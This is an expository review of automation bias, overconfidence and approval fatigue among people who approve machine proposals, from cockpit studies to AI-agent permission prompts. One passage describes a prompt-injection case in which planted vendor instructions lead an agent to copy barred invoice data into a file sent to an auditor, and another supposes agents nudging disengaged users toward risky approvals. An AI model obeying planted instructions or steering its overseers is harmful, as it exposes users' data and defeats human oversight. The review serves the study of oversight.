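# Overconfidence and automation bias in people who approve machine-proposed actions, and whether risk information and training help

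## What it means to approve a machine's proposal

Many automated systems propose an action and wait for a person, called the approver, to accept or refuse it. For example, a decision aid may recommend a course change to an air traffic controller, or a programming tool may ask its user for permission to run a command.

This arrangement is appealing because the machine does the tedious part and nothing happens without human consent. But consent protects people only if the approver can tell a bad proposal from a good one and makes the effort to do so. Since aircraft cockpits were automated, psychologists and engineers have studied whether people manage this. The question has come up again with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, files or a command line.

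### Ten levels of automation

The usual way of placing the approver among other arrangements comes from work on underwater machinery. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their scale of automation has ten levels. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the widely cited version, which in paraphrase runs:

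| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
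| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

At level 5, the approval level, the person only has to approve the machine's choice, and the machine then carries it out. At levels 2 and 3 the person still has to compare options and pick one, and at level 4 the machine picks the action but the person must carry it out.

At level 6, the veto level, the machine acts unless the approver objects, so it goes ahead even if the approver has left the room. At level 5, it would wait for approval.

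*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) restated the scale for pilots and air traffic controllers, using nine levels instead of ten but leaving the approval and veto levels unchanged. On this account, the long argument over whether operators should stay "in the loop" is about which level to choose.

Shneiderman thinks the scale has done harm because designers read it as a trade-off between automation and human control, when a well-designed system can have a great deal of both. Other critics divided the work into stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, executing it), since a machine may do much at one stage and little at another. A system's level on the scale determines who must approve an action, but not how much that person knows when approving it. If the machine gathers and summarises the evidence as well as choosing the action, the approver has to judge its proposal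 by the machine's own summary.

### The approver of an AI agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base a newer scale on the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. A very capable agent can therefore have a low level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each step.

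Their running example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. With the user as consultant (level 3), the agent submits its plan for comment and asks which literature deserves a closer look. With the user as approver (level 4), it shows the plan only for transparency and chooses its own datasets. It returns to the user when it reaches a login screen, when an analysis tool requires a key, or when it needs approval for a report format it has already chosen. At level 5, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

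The approver of a level-4 agent therefore sees less than the approver Sheridan and Verplank described in 1978. Their scale describes a single decision, and at their level 5 the machine carries it out only after the person approves. A level-4 agent makes many decisions without asking between one approval and the next. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for work with many lower-stakes decisions, but the user's remaining tasks include approving consequential actions. A person who has had little involvement in the task must therefore judge its most important part.

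Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", but they leave the question open. They also worry that an agent whose objectives conflict with the user's might gradually lead a disengaged user to approve risky actions. The agent may also fail to recognise which actions are consequential, in which case the user never gets the chance to approve or reject them.

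Systems in use differ in which actions need a person's approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run computing workflows, with three settings. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the agent edits files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but needs approval to submit any workflow or to change anything elsewhere. The designers made it ask before writing to the rest of the home directory because some files there control the agent's own permissions. At "autopilot", the agent doesn't ask for approval at all. Reading logs and documentation needs no approval at any setting.

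A permission prompt is a message in which an agent asks the user to allow one specific action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files. Users had to click "approve" many times, which led to what the post calls approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

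*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approval becomes a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the one in its configuration or in the company's policy. The agent then acts alone after a short delay, even though the system is nominally at the approval level.

### The auditor's file

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval request that looks harmless but isn't. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. While doing this, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it follows them by copying raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

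The request looks acceptable because the user has permitted the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The action is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from several steps earlier, which a prompt showing only the next step leaves out. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a barred recipient, is visible in the request itself.

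If the user says yes, they make an *unsafe approval*, which means they approve a proposal they should have refused. If the agent had put only the totals in the file and a nervous user had refused the proposal, that would be a *wrongful refusal*, which means refusing a proposal that should have been approved. Any fair test of approvers has to count both. In an experiment on requests of this kind, Hossain and colleagues measured the share of violating proposals that people approved and the share of legitimate ones they approved, because an interface can reduce unsafe approvals just by making people reject everything.

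An unsafe approval can have several causes, one of which is *automation bias*. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and note that the harm comes when people favour the system's output despite contradictory information. More precisely, a person shows automation bias when they give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants, and so ignore contrary evidence or never look for it.

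The word "available" matters in the definition because users show automation bias only when they neglect evidence they could have used. Suppose the auditor request comes with a log of the agent's earlier steps, and one entry records the selection of raw rows. A user who approves without opening the log because the agent is usually right shows automation bias. So does a user who reads the entry and decides that the agent must know best. But if the prompt contains only a file name and a recipient, with no history to open, a user who approves it has made an unsafe approval without showing automation bias, because the prompt's designer left out the evidence.

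*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is bad, a bad one takes ten hours to repair, and a thirty-second check catches nine bad proposals in ten. Each check then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.9 × 10 hours of repair, or about 32 seconds, so skipping it makes almost no difference to the total time spent. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, the same check saves more than five minutes, and a person who skips it is complacent. Skipping a check is therefore a fault only when the error rate or the possible damage is high enough, and an approver may not know either figure.

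Complacency and automation bias overlap, since a person who never checks the machine's output also misses any evidence against it. Researchers long studied the two separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, combined them in one model based on attention. It found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Someone who answers permission prompts while doing something else is in much the same position.

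*Calibration* is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred decisions and gets ninety right is well calibrated. Someone equally sure who gets seventy right shows *overconfidence*, which means being surer that a decision is right than one's record justifies. One mistaken yes to the auditor request cannot establish overconfidence; that takes a run of decisions, because even a well-calibrated person who feels 90% sure is wrong one time in ten.

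A well-calibrated person can still be a poor approver. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, a person who approves every proposal with 99% confidence has confidence that exactly matches their accuracy, yet they approve every bad proposal. They are just as confident in the bad proposals as in the good ones.

### Errors of commission and omission

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, Skitka distinguishes two errors people make when they rely on a machine. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information.

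In Skitka's simulated flight task, participants watched gauges they knew were always accurate, while an automated aid they knew was fallible announced events and recommended responses. If a gauge moved into its red zone, the aid did not announce it, and the participant did nothing, that was an error of omission. If the participant followed a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, that was an error of commission. Skitka notes that people can miss a gauge with or without an aid, but can make an error of commission only when there is an aid to follow.

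At the approval level, the errors to expect are errors of commission. The machine waits for the person's answer before acting, so a bad proposal can do damage only if someone approves it. Inattention, the usual source of omissions, leaves the proposal waiting. At the veto level, the expected error is omission, because a bad action goes ahead unless the person notices and stops it in time.

When a machine asks for approval, people can still make errors of omission by missing what it does without asking. In the auditor case, the agent copied the raw rows into the file before it requested anything. A user who had the activity log open at that moment and overlooked the copying made an error of omission, and then made an error of commission by approving the sending. The more an agent does between prompts, the more chances the user has to miss something that leads to a wrong approval later. Still,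 for a person who only answers proposals, nearly every error that lets harm through will be the approval of a proposal they should have rejected.

### What a high approval rate can show

A high approval rate does not by itself show automation bias, because the approved actions may be safe. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggested that manual review can become habitual. It also conceded that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic had a reason to stress the 97% figure, since it was explaining why it had changed the default on most of its plans to a mode that lets the agent work for longer without interruption.

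That concession matters a good deal. Call the share of all proposals that are in fact bad the base rate, *b*. Let *u* be the share of bad proposals that the approver accepts, and *w* the share of good proposals that the approver refuses. The overall approval rate is then

approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*) + *bu*

An approver who is an excellent safeguard can have the same approval rate as one who is useless. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is bad. An approver who stops every bad proposal and wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones approves about 97% of all proposals. So does an approver who stops no bad proposals and wrongly refuses 3% of the good ones.

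An approval rate is informative only alongside the base rate, the share of proposals that are bad. If one proposal in ten were bad, someone who approved 97% of all proposals would be accepting at least 70% of the bad ones, and more if they refused any good ones. Few organisations know the base rate for their own agents, because finding it out requires judging a sample of proposals by a better method than the approvals themselves.

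*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that firms also record how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and that they review a sample of decisions for quality. It describes a more direct test, in which reviewers receive harmless proposals that contain a material error, and the system blocks the action before it takes effect. Because the testers planted the errors, they can measure the share that reviewers accept.

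### Two remedies

One remedy for approvers who accept too many bad proposals is *risk communication*, which means telling the approver, at the moment of decision, what could go wrong with each option, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For the auditor request, the approver might read in the prompt that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, that sending it would give the auditor barred data, and that refusing would delay the audit by an hour. This can help only if a person or program has found the raw rows in time to mention them in the prompt.

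The other is regular training, in which approvers learn how the system fails and practise catching it. Sheridan told pilots and controllers that appropriate trust in automation takes training, time and interaction, and advised them to learn the logic of how it operates. Training is more demanding for approvers than a better prompt, because they have to remember the lesson until a bad proposal arrives, perhaps months later and after thousands of good ones.

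## Theories of why approvers defer and feel too sure

An approver may accept a bad proposal because checking doesn't seem worth the effort, because the proposal looks just like a good one, because they have stopped looking, or because they trust the machine too much. Researchers have built a theory around each cause. A risk label or training course that addresses one cause may do nothing about another.

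### The cost of checking

On the simplest theory, approvers check when checking pays. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from an automated decision as the probability that the system fails, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the severity of the harm. An approver's check reduces the middle probability, so it pays when

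base rate × chance of catching the fault × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $1 of the approver's time and catches 80% of bad proposals, and each bad proposal that gets through costs $500. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, a check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 = $4, so the approver should make it. If one in a thousand is bad, the check is worth $0.40, and a sensible approver skips it. A check breaks even when one proposal in 400 is bad.

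Risk communication can change whether checking is worth its cost without making anyone more diligent. If one in a thousand proposals is bad, checking 200 of them costs $200 and saves $80 on average. Now suppose a risk label picks out 20 proposals that carry 90% of the risk. Each labelled proposal has a 0.9% chance of being bad, so checking it saves $3.60 on average, while checking any of the other 180 saves about $0.04. Checking only the labelled proposals costs $20 and saves $72 on average.

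The label helps because it separates riskier proposals from safer ones. A warning on all 200 proposals leaves the risk of each at one in a thousand. Such a warning should change nothing for an approver who already knew the figures, though it might help one who had underestimated the risk.

Training could make checks more thorough or quicker. In this example, greater thoroughness alone wouldn't make checking worthwhile, because if one proposal in a thousand is bad, even a check that caught every bad proposal would be worth only $0.50. For the original check to be worthwhile, training would have to make it quick enough to cost less than $0.40.

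Real approvers also choose how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking an AI's draft as a search. If a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), so each extra minute adds less than the one before. If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed fault loses 600, checking saves time overall only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that rate, a worker who knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time always lets faults through in about 0.85% of drafts. If the machine improves from 10% faulty drafts to 2%, the worker spends less time checking and lets through just as many faults.

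Lijo also calculates how much time misplaced trust wastes. A worker who underestimates the machine's error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes a draft, but lets through ten times as many faults and loses 33.5 minutes overall once the time spent dealing with them is counted. This holds if the true error rate is above 8.5%. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. If the model is right, accurate figures on the error rate help overly optimistic approvers most.

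An approver's choice depends on the part of the loss they expect to bear. If they bear a tenth of it, a check worth $4 to their employer is worth $0.40 to them, and they will skip it even though their employer would want it made. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls shallow review the rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, and objects that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait".

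*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the reward for being right. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, participants who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers as often as those who saw only the AI's answer. On hard mazes, where following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, the explanation reduced overreliance. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further, and so did a larger payment for correct answers. People therefore adjust their checking to the effort and the reward involved, though the studies don't establish that they check the right amount.

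### Telling bad proposals from good ones

Some approvers look carefully and still get it wrong. Signal detection theory, a theory of how observers pick out faint signals from noise, separates two reasons for this. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the ability to tell bad proposals from good ones. The *criterion*, written *c*, is how much evidence of a fault the approver needs before refusing. If *H* is the share of bad proposals that the approver refuses, and *F* is the share of good proposals that they refuse, then

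d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An approver who refuses 84% of bad proposals and 16% of good ones has a d′ of 2 and a *c* of 0. One who refuses 50% of bad proposals and 2.3% of good ones also has a d′ of 2, but a *c* of 1. Both approvers distinguish bad proposals from good ones equally well, but the second needs more evidence before refusing.

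How much evidence should an approver want? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard answer. The approver should refuse when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a bad proposal as from a good one, where

β* = (share of good proposals ÷ share of bad ones) × (cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ cost of an unsafe approval)

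and each cost includes the benefit that the right answer would have brought.

This formula explains why people miss rare faults more often. Suppose an approver has a d′ of 2, a wrongful refusal costs $20 and an unsafe approval costs $500. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, β* is about 4, and the best policy refuses 62% of the bad proposals and 5% of the good ones. If one in a thousand is bad, β* is about 40, and the same approver should refuse only 20% of the bad proposals and 0.2% of the good ones. They then accept 80% of the bad proposals instead of 38%, although their ability hasn't changed and their reasoning is correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, so missing most rare faults doesn't by itself prove over-reliance.

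A risk label that sorts proposals helps here too. With the label from the earlier example, which marks 20 of 200 proposals that hold 90% of the danger, the best policy catches about 60% of the bad proposals that carry the label and under 3% of those that don't. Overall it catches 54%, compared with 20% without a label. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the general rule that a person working with a fallible classifier should use one of two criteria, depending on the classifier's output. The drawback is that a person who follows this rule will approve nearly every bad proposal that the labeller misses.

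A warning that only alarms approvers makes them refuse more readily (a lower criterion, *c*) but no better at telling bad proposals from good ones (the same d′). If a warning moves the approver with a *c* of 1 to a *c* of 0, they catch 84% of bad proposals instead of 50%. But if one proposal in a thousand is bad, they stop only about a third of one more bad proposal per thousand, while wrongly refusing about 137 more good ones.

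Training raises d′, the ability to tell bad proposals from good ones, if it teaches people the signs of a bad proposal and those signs are visible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says the cues must be accessible, observable and timely, and the person must be able to notice them. Permission prompts often don't make the cues accessible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show the command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. If approvers have only the prompt to judge by, their d′ for such requests is close to zero, and training can't raise it.

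*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that changing an interface can shift how much evidence people require while their overall accuracy stays the same. Trials of risk information or training should therefore report sensitivity (d′) and this evidence threshold (the criterion) separately.

### Attention, carelessness and habituation

Both theories so far assume that the approver decides how hard to look. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review focuses instead on attention. In their model, a person's tendency to rely on a system depends on their attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. When other work competes for their attention, this tendency leads them to look less at the underlying evidence, or to look at it without taking it in. The lapse has no visible effect until the machine is wrong, when the person overlooks the fault or follows the bad advice.

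Their model also contains a feedback loop. Each unchecked output that turns out well reinforces the habit of not checking, a process called learned carelessness. A visible failure has the opposite effect, but it may take a long time to occur. If one proposal in a thousand is bad, an approver who never checks has a 90% chance of encountering no bad ones in the first hundred.

A record like that is weaker evidence than it feels. If someone checks a hundred proposals and finds no bad ones, the standard statistical bound that Lijo applies to AI drafts gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 3% are bad. In the $500 example, a check is worth its cost if more than 0.25% of proposals are bad, and it would take about 1,200 clean checks to establish that the rate is below 0.25%. An approver who hasn't checked knows even less, because the harm from a bad approval may go unseen.

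If learned carelessness is the cause, telling approvers the true base rate should help, since their own experience misleads them. Training in which the machine visibly fails should also help, though the benefit should fade after a long run of good proposals. But Parasuraman and Manzey themselves concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

Divided attention can't fully explain automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people who had only one task, such as interpreting a computer-read heart trace.

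Habituation is a simpler process, in which people respond less and less to a message that repeats without consequence. A user can stop reading permission prompts without forming any belief about how reliable the agent is.

If approvers have habituated to the prompt, they will also come to ignore a risk warning that is worded the same way every time. A warning that appears rarely and differs from case to case should hold their attention longer. Training can do little about habituation, because approvers already know what to do and aren't reading.

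In records of real work, habituation is hard to tell from justified trust. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

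Yu and colleagues favour habituation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as deeply as before. But under the cost-of-checking theory, a reviewer who correctly concludes that fewer changes are bad should also inspect less. Better code also leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality, and that if it had improved, the rise in approvals would be rational. Deciding between the two explanations would require an independent count of the defects in the code the agents submitted and in the code the reviewers approved.

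### Why approvers feel sure

Inattention explains why approvers miss faults, but not why they feel confident afterwards. One theory is that people compare their trust in the machine with their trust in themselves, and misjudge the machine, themselves or both. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human one. Participants who were told why the aid might err then trusted it more, even though they had learned that it had made twice as many errors as they did.

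That result complicates risk communication. Perhaps users see an error with a known cause as an exception that they will recognise. If so, telling approvers how an agent can fail might reassure them, and it would be safer to tell them plainly how often it fails.

Approvers also take a plausible process as proof of a good result. They usually can't see what an action will do before it happens, so they judge the plan or the reasons offered for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and others in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy.

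A tidy plan is good evidence that a proposal is good only if bad proposals tend to lack one. If 95% of good proposals and 90% of bad ones come with a tidy plan, seeing one improves the odds that the proposal is good by a factor of only 1.06. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that the system that acted may also write the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence. An approver who reads all three may feel that three sources agree, when all three rest on the same mistaken premise.

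A long account of the agent's steps could also make people less willing to approve an action. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) contrasts two possible effects of apparent rigour on an overseer: it might make errors harder to catch, which lowers d′, or give the overseer more to doubt, which shifts the criterion towards refusal. The paper's hypotheses concern language models as overseers, so they would need separate tests on people.

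Anchoring, the pull of a figure or answer that a person sees before forming their own, can produce overconfidence even in someone who reasons carefully. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, the machine classifies 90% of them correctly, and the approver working alone gets 70% right. If the two judge independently and agree, the odds that they are right are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 21 to 1, a probability of about 95%. But if the approver agrees only because they saw the machine's answer first, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability is still 90%. An approver who treats that agreement as a second opinion will feel 95% sure but be right only 90% of the time.

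Mitchell and colleagues suggest having users record their own decision before they see the agent's. On this theory, information about the risks of each option should also help more if it arrives before the recommendation and comes from somewhere other than the agent. Training should give approvers regular feedback on which of their decisions were right, because in ordinary work they seldom find out.

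### Is deference a bias or a saving of effort?

Much of the above makes deference look reasonable rather than biased, at least when checking isn't worth the effort or the machine is the better judge. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) points out that nobody can say people over-rely on a system without first defining how much checking would be best. Both those who call deference a bias and those who don't can accept this. More checking isn't always better, and people often make the joint result worse when they intervene to improve it.

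Jovchevski and colleagues defend the idea of automation bias by distinguishing a weak form from a strong one. *Weak* automation bias is following the machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, which they regard as a kind of negligence. *Strong* automation bias is following the machine even after attending to that evidence. They count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise it as contradictory. If finding it would place an unreasonable burden on the approver, because of the workload or a bad display, then missing it is not bias. They thereby concede a good deal to the cost-of-checking theory, since how hard a check is helps determine whether skipping it was biased.

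The argument is therefore mainly about the strong form of automation bias, in which a person sees contrary evidence and still follows the machine. A sceptic can say that such a person may have little confidence in their own judgement and good reason to think the machine's is better, so deferring would be rational. On this view, only people who are sure the machine is wrong and follow it anyway would show strong bias, and there may be no such people.

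Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, regardless of the user's self-confidence. They give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI scoring system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data under-represent people with irregular gig income, like this applicant, but follows the score because it is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased, however unsure the officer felt.

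The example refutes the claim that low confidence always excuses deference, but only because the officer has a specific reason to distrust this score. Without that reason, an officer who is right 70% of the time will make better decisions by deferring to a system that is right 90% of the time, even though deferring will sometimes overturn a correct first judgement.

The same difficulty affects the evidence they cite from Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own earlier assessment for a contradictory AI recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues count 38 of these switches as strong bias because the expert gave up a correct assessment for wrong advice. The other 29 switches improved accuracy. Switching hurt accuracy slightly more often than it helped, but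 a split this uneven could easily arise by chance.

Better evidence comes from a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among participants who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. A wish to save effort doesn't explain this well, because the participants had already made their own judgment. They may have thought the AI knew something they didn't, and whether that was reasonable depends on how good such advice generally is.

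Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, especially when a system is far better than people at a task that people can't verify in reasonable time. But they object on moral grounds to deference in decisions about life, liberty or health. In these decisions, an organisation keeps a person in the process to weigh the reasons in the particular case, and an approver doesn't fulfil that duty by deferring to a system because it is usually right. The objection concerns what approvers owe to the people affected, so it could hold even where deference produces fewer errors.

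They also distinguish bias from deference under institutional pressure. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable. They preferred to use the tools anyway because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision, an incentive that risk labels and training would not change.

An experiment could separate saved effort from strong bias by giving approvers a high-stakes decision and showing them contrary evidence on the screen that takes no effort to understand. Approvers who were only saving effort should then stop accepting bad proposals. Any remaining deference beyond what the machine's accuracy justifies is strong bias. Risk communication should work well on people who are saving effort and less well on people who have already seen a warning sign and discounted it.

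### Whether oversight wears away the skill it needs

Training can work only if approvers can acquire the necessary skill and keep it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, gives reasons to doubt this. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. After enough time monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one, and taking over is likely to require unusual skill.

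Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking operators to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Operators can't follow its calculations in real time, because it takes in more factors, more quickly, than they can. They can judge only whether the outcome seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task" if human judgement wasn't good enough for the decisions in the first place.

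This argument implies that classroom teaching without practice will fail, because people neither understand the material well nor remember it. Operators need time at the controls in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the practice should teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

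Bainbridge also doubted the value of displays that help the operator monitor, because a computer that can work out the correct values could do the monitoring and raise the alarm itself. By the same reasoning, a program that can produce an accurate risk label could often block the action. The label is still useful when the program can detect a danger but can't determine whether the user would accept it.

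Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of a system, a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. If tired approvers accept whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are harder to oversee. The paper's remedies include working regularly without AI, rotating between tasks, and planting known errors in an agent's output. Bainbridge had advised against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. Approvers who know that some errors are planted might not lose trust in this way, but they might also behave differently from approvers who don't know.

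Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't establish that skill declines. Much of their evidence comes from users' own reports and from studies of people who used AI for work such as writing essays. Those people lost practice at the work itself. This doesn't by itself show that approving proposals erodes the ability to judge them, since approving is also a kind of practice.

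To test directly whether overseeing an agent erodes skill, researchers could randomly assign skilled workers to spend several months approving the agent's proposals, doing the same work by hand, or alternating between the two. Before and after, everyone would judge a set of proposals, some with planted faults, with ample time and instructions to check each one. If oversight erodes skill, the ability to tell faulty proposals from sound ones (d′) should fall in the group that only approved, but not in the others. If those approvers had only become careless, their d′ should not fall, because the test would make them check every proposal.

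## Experiments with decision aids in cockpits and clinics

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested whether a machine's advice causes errors by comparing two groups of students on the simulated flight task described earlier. Both groups had gauges, but only one also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while those without it responded to the same problems 97% of the time. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

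The other group has no equivalent of that last figure, because people without an aid had no advice to follow. But the gauges were always accurate, and checking them would have prevented most of these errors.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already tested professionals in *Automation Bias* (1998), in which 25 airline pilots flew a simulator where a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The other indicators showed a healthy engine, but the pilots shut it down anyway. This could be defended as caution, since ignoring a real fire is far more dangerous than flying with one engine fewer. The pilots' memories are harder to defend, because about two-thirds recalled at least one other sign of fire when there had been none. Such a false memory would make a pilot more confident in the decision than the evidence justified.

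### Consenting to a clearance

In both of those studies, the aid gave advice and the person carried it out. Olson and Sarter (2001) studied the approval level itself in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions assigning a route or an altitude. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the proposed action or step in.

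Olson and Sarter (1999) define two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong for the flight, for example when it tells the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want.

Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits stored for the descent, on the assumption that the pilot will want a new descent path. If the new runway is parallel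 to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. The runway changes as the pilot requested, so nothing prompts the pilot to look for missing limits.

Olson argues that pilots of automated aircraft have stopped scanning all their instruments and instead check the few that should confirm what they expect. This lets them notice when the automation does too little, because the expected change doesn't appear, but they miss anything extra it does because they have no reason to check the instruments that would show it. Approvers of AI agents have the same problem if they check that an agent did what they asked but not what else it did.

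Automation can also make goal conflicts harder to spot. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which one system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to descend to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them lost time troubleshooting the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty.

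In a dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts, so too much trust in the automation doesn't explain these failures. Perhaps pilots who understood the automation poorly both distrusted it and couldn't predict what it would do. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and pilots' difficulty in forming expectations of its behaviour. If they are right, urging approvers to be more sceptical would do little good. Approvers would need to see what the machine is about to do, or know the system well enough to predict it.

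### A poor route, suggested first

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested whether the timing of a suggestion matters. Thirty airline pilots were randomly assigned, ten to a group, to three versions of a tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes and the computer calculated fuel use and arrival time. The second version could also find a route on request, within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain. The third showed a suggested route as soon as the case began, and the pilot could accept it, keep the original route or work out another. All three versions provided the same weather data.

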